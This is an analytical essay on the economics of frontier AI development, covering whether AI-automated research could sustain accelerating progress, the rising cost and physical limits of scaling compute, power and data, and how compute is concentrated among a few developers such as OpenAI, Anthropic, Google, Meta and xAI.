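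None of these figures measures how many better methods the companies found. People tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves them, large amounts of code are easy to produce, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in an input rather than a result. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, also self-reported. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* avoids self-reporting by examining the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Contributors merged work requiring very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8 per cent a year later. This is evidence of faster engineering, but it comes from one product and concerns software more than research.

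Pachocki says automation played a smaller part in the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But he thinks it could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof by reasoning, but it needs experiments to find out whether a new architecture will still have an advantage at 10²⁶ operations.

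Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI systems to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making existing models run faster, and least with architectures. Some of the easier targets also offer limited gains. If a program already uses half of a processor's capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast. An agent that keeps or discards each change after a short test on a small model would collect many gains of the size in the ablation table, but would often discard an advance as important as the transformer. It could avoid this by training models of several sizes and comparing how quickly performance improves with size, but every test would then require more compute.

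### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop from better AI systems to better methods and back is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- the percentage by which methods eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
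- the number of points the index rises for a given proportional improvement in methods

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The first is estimated at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at 6.5, the number of points gained when effective compute rises about 2.7-fold. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each new point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

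The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the engineers' fourfold estimate is right, productivity rose by about 9 per cent for each point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). One extra point would then lead to about 0.56 of a further point, which would lead to another 0.32, and so on, with the total, including the first point, approaching 2.3. A loop of that strength would more than double the long-run effect of other progress, but it could not continue without that progress.

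This result depends heavily on the first quantity. Ho's best guess for all algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. With research effort still tripling, the first quantity becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold falls to a little over 7 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent estimate, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because of the compute companies devote to coding agents. Either correction would weaken the loop. They also expect each new point of capability to help research more than the last, so models that fall short of the threshold now might soon reach it.

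The calculation treats AI research as one activity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can speed it up. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to grow quickly. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited compute for them, output would rise at most about sixfold. If only capability grows, a fixed number of processors has to cover more and more tasks.

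Tadepalli estimates a rate of return for both capability and efficiency, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimate for capability is well above 1, at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate for efficiency is just above 1, at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations. This never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The most important unknown here too is therefore how fast methods improve.

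The 49 per cent figure covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. Tadepalli leaves out the compute that laboratories need to run experiments and train each new model, so the figure would be lower if compute for either runs short. If experiments and researchers are perfect complements, a million AI researchers sharing today's processors would soon be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that both constraints would slow progress but argues for plausible ways around them. Designing better small experiments is an obvious candidate, and how much it helps depends on how many of the remaining discoveries can be recognised as valuable at small scale.

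## In what sense is scaling easier, and what limits it?

Finding a better method takes experiments and skilled people, and nobody knows in advance when it will work. Training a larger model with the present method seems simpler, and Chan and colleagues call it "in some sense easier". They could mean that its results are more predictable, and the evidence for that is good. They could also mean that money can buy it or that a developer can do it repeatedly, and the evidence for both is mixed. Or they could mean that it gives more capability per dollar, which was probably false in 2025.

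### Predictable returns

Before an expensive training run, a developer can train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. Developers have no comparable formula for predicting the results of a research project. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is a good test of how much this predictability helps.

GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how well it should have performed using the benchmark scores of the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. These models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so their methods probably changed little, and their scores show roughly how much a given multiple of pretraining compute should add. GPT-4.5 did at least as well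 as this trend implied.

OpenAI seems to have been disappointed anyway. Josh You of Epoch AI believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He is an outsider, but the general point doesn't depend on his account. A developer can use a scaling law to forecast what its own method will yield at a larger size, but not whether a rival has found a method that yields more.

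GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the tenfold figure also suggests that Mertens and colleagues overstated GPT-4.5's compute about twentyfold. With the lower number, compute accounts for about 75% of the improvement since Llama 2 instead of more than 100%.

### What money can buy

Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars. In May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much, and judged that three of them (Meta, xAI and Google) had achieved too little for the money. This is harsh on Google, since the judgement relies partly on an informal survey of programmers' favourite tools, and the essay acknowledges that Google's results were much better than those of the other two.

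xAI is the clearest case. It built two gigantic data centres in record time, and has since agreed to rent all of the first and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its money did buy a leading model for a while, although Grok 4 took roughly five times the training compute of the similarly capable GPT-5.

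Scaling also depends on scarce researchers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the full cost of developing several frontier models, including experiments. Research staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of it, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power in 2025 when Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, so he evidently did not think the chips would be enough.

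A company can order chips at a known price and with a delivery date, though they sometimes arrive late. It can also hire people who are likely to have new insights, but it can't know in advance what a discovery will cost or when it will come.

### Repeating it at ten times the size

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Engineers could not achieve this growth just by repeating what they had done before. GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company had to train it across several. OpenAI also could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*.

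An OpenAI speaker in that discussion named fault tolerance as a requirement for the next tenfold increase. Suppose a chip fails on average once in five years. A run on 100,000 chips would then have a failure about every 26 minutes, and a run on a million chips would have one about every two and a half minutes. If each failure stops the whole run, a large enough run never finishes.

Scaling up can also mean repeating a mistake. A developer who kept following Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour parameters over text would have wasted more compute with every larger run. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Scaling well therefore required an insight about how to balance parameters and text, even though the idea of making everything bigger was already familiar.

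### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining to follow that pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new reasoning training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows. Then they learned to triple post-training with at least as much benefit as tripling pretraining. If a model takes 100 units of pretraining and 1 of post-training, tripling pretraining raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training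 raises it to 103. The same gain in capability therefore takes 2 per cent more compute instead of nearly 200 per cent more.

Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as a conventional model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The dollar amounts only show the proportions, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than the conventional model in the example.

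This explains how OpenAI could manage with less, but not why it didn't apply the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It probably didn't have time. Reasoning training requires practice material that people have to design and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A large model is also expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. Epoch AI doubts that the running cost was decisive, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

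The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total compute budget for research and development was due to rise by about $4 billion in 2025. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of $390 million for the GPT-4.5 run, that increase would have paid for a run ten times as large. Not all of the extra money went into reasoning methods, but it is far from clear that developing the insight cost OpenAI less than scaling would have, although it was certainly cheaper for those who could use the idea afterwards.

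Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs soon because post-training can no longer give large gains for little extra compute once it uses as much compute as pretraining. Ord also argued this. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, but the rapid fall in its pretraining loss during 2026 is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast.

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute follows the largest training runs, and the episode also shows that these did not always produce the best models. At that rate, compute would have grown 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

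### The rising cost of a training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates the cost of a final training run by multiplying the hours of chip use by the depreciated price of the chips, then adding 23 per cent for networking, plus the cost of energy. According to Epoch AI's summary, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) looked only at the largest models and found growth equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year.

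These estimates cover different models and periods, so they don't prove that cost growth has sped up. But small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in cost over several years. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. Five years of growth at 2.4-fold a year would bring the largest run to about $40 billion, and at 3.5-fold a year to about $260 billion. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) thought trillion-dollar runs were possible by the end of the decade if the trends at the time continued.

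Chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.49 by the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending gives 5.2, close to the actual annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from spending more money and a quarter from cheaper computation.

Some of the money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, but thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because the developer is stuck with old methods while its competitors adopt new ones. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, and further growth in compute will then have to come from more or better chips.

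### How much more can companies spend?

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The money pays for far more than training, since the same data centres run finished models and serve other cloud customers.

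Google, Meta and Amazon together have begun to spend more cash than their operations bring in. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports.

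Investors have reacted unevenly. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent after its results, while Microsoft's rose at first. Alphabet's search business had also slowed, so investors weren't reacting only to its AI spending. Alphabet still expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期*, and Bank of America thinks the large cloud companies together could spend up to $1.16 trillion.

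OpenAI has grown even faster than its suppliers. Its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Allowing for better chips, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI points out that this can't last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

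To keep quadrupling, they would then need the whole industry to produce four times as much computing power each year as the year before. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 6 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

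A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, similarly argues that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can no longer sustain the pace, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute will take until about 2050. That date is plausible because, if budgets stay flat and chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49 per cent a year, another 10,000-fold increase takes 23 years.

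### A 2024 forecast for 2030

Even if companies are willing to pay for scaling, they also need enough chips, power and data. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined these physical limits and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and about what training runs would reach if their compute grew fourfold a year.

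| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time that signals take to pass through the network and between chips. Training has to finish one update before starting the next, so beyond a certain point extra chips don't shorten the run.

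The forecast did well at first. Training compute growing fourfold a year from GPT-4, released in March 2023, would reach about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about that much compute. Developers have disclosed too little since then to extend the comparison. From Grok 4, the largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030, slower than the past trend.

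### Chips and memory

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about the total for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The 2024 study assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's total, so that total would have to be about 100 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that level by late 2027.

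Chip production is thus ahead of what the forecast required. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations, or 20 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown twice as fast. Training for longer makes up part of the difference. For the rest, each record run must use a larger share of the world's chips than the last, and that share also has a limit.

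Buyers already compete for the available computing capacity. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and its finance chief expects higher memory costs. The 2024 study identified memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as the main bottleneck in production.

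Training also competes for compute with running the models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better software and hardware design help somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

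### Electricity

In the 2024 study's projections, power is the first physical limit that developers reach. The estimate starts from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. The chips needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips should be four times as efficient by 2030, arithmetic at lower precision should halve the energy needed, and a run lasting three times as long needs a third of the power. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 leaves a factor of about 200, so the run would draw about 6 gigawatts. A later analysis by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030.

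Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. Electricity would be such a small part of the total that a developer could afford to pay far more for it, but getting enough in time is difficult. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, while the study allowed three to five years for a large expansion of the power supply. Developers can avoid some of the delay by splitting a training run between sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, although sites are harder to synchronise the farther apart they are.

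### Text, and what can replace it

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the study estimated that the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole indexed web would be enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, which is less than half the 2030 forecast. Much of the web is also poor training material. Filtering for one well-known collection removes about 85 per cent of its initial tokens. Developers can partly make up for this by training on good text several times.

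According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. There is little public sign of a shortage yet. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though OpenAI measured it on code, where synthetic data is easiest to make.

Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, but researchers don't know how much this data would improve a model's reasoning or use of language. Synthetic data is more promising for agents. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model write millions of solutions and keep those that pass. Reinforcement learning also takes advantage of answers that are easy to check.

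This shifts the shortage from text to training environments. Developers can't download a realistic accounting department for an agent to practise in, so people have to build one, along with a reliable way to score the agent's work. Epoch AI lists the speed of building such environments as one of the likely limits on post-training. More compute allows more attempts in each environment, but it helps less once the agent has learned what it can there. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, as some of the experiments suggest, it also won't fully make up for the shortage of text.

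### What a power law costs

Even with unlimited chips, power and data, the form of the scaling laws would make progress expensive. When a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, the two exponents in the corrected Chinchilla formula combine into one:

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−0.178)

The avoidable loss, the part that scaling can remove, is proportional to C^(-0.178), where C is training compute. Halving this loss takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)), and halving it again takes another factor of 49. If a developer starts with a $500 million run and keeps its methods and chips the same, the first halving costs about $24 billion and the second about $1.2 trillion.

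The cost of agency rises less abruptly if Whitfill and colleagues are right that doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute with methods unchanged. The first doubling would bring the $500 million run to $2.3 billion, and the fifth would bring it to about $1 trillion. The forecast for each doubling would be the same, with 4.6 times the compute giving twice the time horizon, but a company that found the first easy to approve might be unable to pay for the fifth.

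## Does reliance on scale concentrate capability in a few developers?

If each doubling of the time horizon costs several times as much as the one before, fewer companies can afford each one. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect large industrial laboratories to continue to deploy and profit most from agentic systems. But ten companies could each pay for a very expensive training run if the market were big enough, so concentration depends on how the cost compares with the revenue each developer can expect, and on whether leading for a while makes it easier to stay ahead.

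### Why size helps a developer

A developer pays for experiments and training once, however many people use the result. OpenAI's compute for research and development was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI says the company serves around one billion users, or about $9 per user. A rival that spent the same on an equally good model but had 50 million users would need to recover $180 from each. The rival could charge more, lose money, or spend less on research and probably fall behind. The cost of running the model rises roughly in line with use, so it gives the larger company no such advantage.

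Revenue then pays for more compute, so customers of current models in effect help fund the next ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Its compute spending was reportedly set to double over the same months, from about $3 billion a quarter to $6 billion.

The same chips can serve customers, run experiments and train new models. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. MIT researchers had eight graphics processors when they measured how the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A laboratory with more chips can test scale-dependent methods at sizes large enough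 for their advantages to appear.

These uses also compete for computing capacity. Second Thoughts reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's services failed remarkably often, and that clumsy attempts to free up capacity had made Claude Code worse on at least three occasions, once for more than a month. A developer whose product succeeds faster than expected may have to choose between serving its current customers and training its next model.

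*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examined over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold each year, while their hardware costs and power needs doubled. At that rate, the hardware needed to compete at the frontier becomes 32 times as expensive in five years.

Newcomers can avoid part of this cost by renting chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a start-up doesn't have to build a data centre before it can train a model, but it does need investors to pay the rent until revenue arrives. Second Thoughts notes that hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more. xAI's final training run for Grok 4 cost about $500 million.

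### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Chan and colleagues cite Ganguli and colleagues (2022) as evidence that large laboratories lead. Ganguli and colleagues found that industry had come to dominate large-scale results in machine learning. This is good evidence that universities cannot keep up at the largest scale, but weaker evidence that capability is concentrated in a few developers, because the finding is equally consistent with two industry laboratories at the frontier or fifty. Producing a large-scale result is also different from deploying a product and making money from it.

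Chip ownership is a more direct measure of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. It starts with the main chipmakers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company reports and outside analysts' figures. Nvidia's disclosures also show that its four or five largest customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue.

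Google is the largest owner of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs, which it designs itself. The supply of TPUs is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

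These companies don't use all their chips to develop leading models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they also rent chips to customers and use them for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see and adding AI features to search. Separate estimates cover the compute that the five best-resourced developers used for research, training and running their models in December 2025.

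| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were working worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, so the five had between 38 and 51 per cent. The largest had less than three times as much as the fifth-largest, and the intervals for the top four all overlap. Compute for frontier AI was therefore concentrated among very few developers, but no single developer had most of it.

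The rest of the world's AI compute went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models and to fields such as robotics and biology. Much of it belongs to companies that could rent it to a new competitor. That competitor's obstacle is the cost of assembling a million chips' worth of compute at once, not a shortage of chips outside the leading laboratories.

AI compute is distributed more unevenly among countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The ownership estimate puts Chinese companies' share at a little over 5 per cent. The two figures for China differ partly because the second excludes smuggled chips and counts by owner rather than by location.

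Smuggling is hard to measure, but trade statistics provide some evidence of it. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even that would close little of the gap, which is millions of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the estimated total for xAI's Colossus 2.

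### More chips, more agents

A company with extra inference capacity can serve more chatbot users, but with agents it can also use that capacity to do more of its own work. OpenAI could set 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem because it had the computing capacity to run them. A mathematician with the same model and a single server could not have done this. Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long agentic jobs now make up most of the traffic of commercial AI services.

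The table above probably understates how unequal developers are in this respect. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but an agent in the middle of a long job also needs chip memory to hold the record of that job while the model writes its next action. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, measures how many such agents a chip can serve at once. Each simulated request has a stored context of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

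By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips is equivalent to eight H200s from the previous generation. Nvidia's two newest families (Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra) made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents. They could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as all other chips combined, which had the same total peak computing power. A developer that bought the newest chips early, or rents them from a cloud company, has a bigger advantage in agents than its total compute suggests.

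The estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year (90 per cent interval 4.2 to 5.1) also comes from this index. The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 handled only about half the predicted traffic. The advantage of the newest chips may also shrink, because Nvidia's next platform should be only about 2.2 times better than the GB300. A developer that falls one generation behind in 2027 would then lose much less than one that missed the last change.

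A shortage of capacity would make these differences matter more. If demand keeps outrunning supply, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive, particularly for long agentic jobs, and ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. A laboratory doesn't pay its own list prices, but whenever its staff use an agent that it could have rented to a customer, it gives up what the customer would have paid.

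Laboratories nonetheless seem very willing to give up that revenue. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, measured at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that pace would be a 4,096-fold increase, so it can't last long. If these agents speed up research, OpenAI is using part of its inference capacity to improve its models. The size of that effect is uncertain, for the same reasons that all the companies' claims about their own productivity are uncertain.

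Selling agents spreads some of this advantage to competitors. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. Anthropic was thus helping a rival develop models in return for payment. A laboratory that kept its best agent to itself would avoid this, but would lose the revenue that would have paid for its next model.

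Safety gives laboratories another reason to hold capabilities back. OpenAI restricts the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra because they could do a great deal of harm if misused. As a result, the best system most people can use is no longer the best one in existence, and OpenAI has a large say in who gets the better one. This kind of concentration would remain even if compute were cheap, as long as the company thought wider access too dangerous.

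One argument for concentrating capability in a few developers is that their lead gives defenders time. In *AI #197*, written after a series of advances in breaking encryption, Mowshowitz argues that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, and that things would be worse if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can resist the new attacks. The argument holds only if the companies use their lead well and keep it long enough for everyone else to change their systems.

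### Money that didn't buy the lead

Meta is the usual example of a company with plenty of chips and disappointing models, but its AI laboratory used only some of those chips. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. By the estimate in the table, however, its laboratory was using little more than half as much compute as OpenAI, which makes the comparison less damning. Outside estimates in mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's chips were used to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI dates the company's decisive turn towards frontier AI to late 2025. Second Thoughts judged in May 2026 that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and blamed internal dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.

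xAI is also an imperfect counterexample. It had spectacular data centres but the smallest total of the five, about a third of OpenAI's. Having most of its chips in two neighbouring sites may have helped it to carry out one huge training run, and Grok 4 was briefly among the best models available. It left less for experiments and for serving customers.

Anthropic provides a better test, because it did well with less compute. It spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on rented compute in both 2024 and 2025, and it probably had less compute than Google DeepMind too. Yet according to Second Thoughts, almost all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the most important areas, especially coding agents. In September 2026, after OpenAI had recovered, its GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.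 On the software engineering version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164.

This seems to conflict with Mertens and colleagues, who attributed most progress at the frontier to compute and concluded that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it. But what happened is roughly consistent with their estimates. They estimate that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. If training compute differs between the five developers as much as total compute does, the largest has 2.8 times as much as the smallest, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 59 per cent. A developer with better data or methods can overcome such a gap, especially since efficiency varied about fortyfold even between models from the same company.

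A hundredfold advantage in compute, by contrast, would raise a score from 50 to 83 per cent on the same slope, and very few differences in method could offset that. So the five can overtake one another while almost everyone else stays behind. This is only a rough guide to agents, because the slope comes from exam questions and the developers divide their compute in different ways.

Anthropic also kept adding compute while it was in the lead. In April 2026 it agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. It then rented all of xAI's first data centre, Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. In this case, revenue from better models paid for more compute. Researchers who found that the best developers had the most chips would therefore have to establish which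 came first.

The Colossus deal is evidence that failures like xAI's can concentrate capability in fewer developers. xAI had spent enough to compete, but when its models attracted too few customers, it rented its chips to a developer whose models attracted more. It has also rented some to Google. In late November, Mowshowitz suggested in *AI #196* that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute". Because scale isn't sufficient for success, some rich companies drop out, and the remaining developers can take over their hardware.

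Google may be harder to dislodge. Its search and advertising businesses can pay for several unsuccessful models, and it owns more chips than anyone. Mowshowitz describes the early reaction to its newer Gemini Neon as remarkably positive, so the harsh verdict on Google from May 2026 already looks dated. Companies with other income can keep the number of serious contenders above two for as long as their shareholders accept the cost.

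### Who profits

Chan and colleagues expected large laboratories both to deploy agentic systems and to profit most from them. The prediction about deployment has held up well, but the one about profit is less certain because much of the laboratories' revenue goes to the owners of the chips. Anthropic reportedly spent $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is a rate of $24 billion a year, more than half of the $45 billion a year that its revenue was approaching in May. Some of the money went to two competitors, Google and xAI's parent company.

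Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one compute provider by renting from several. It has also planned to buy many TPUs of its own, according to Epoch AI. But while chips remain scarce, their owners are in a strong position to raise the rent when a customer's revenue rises.

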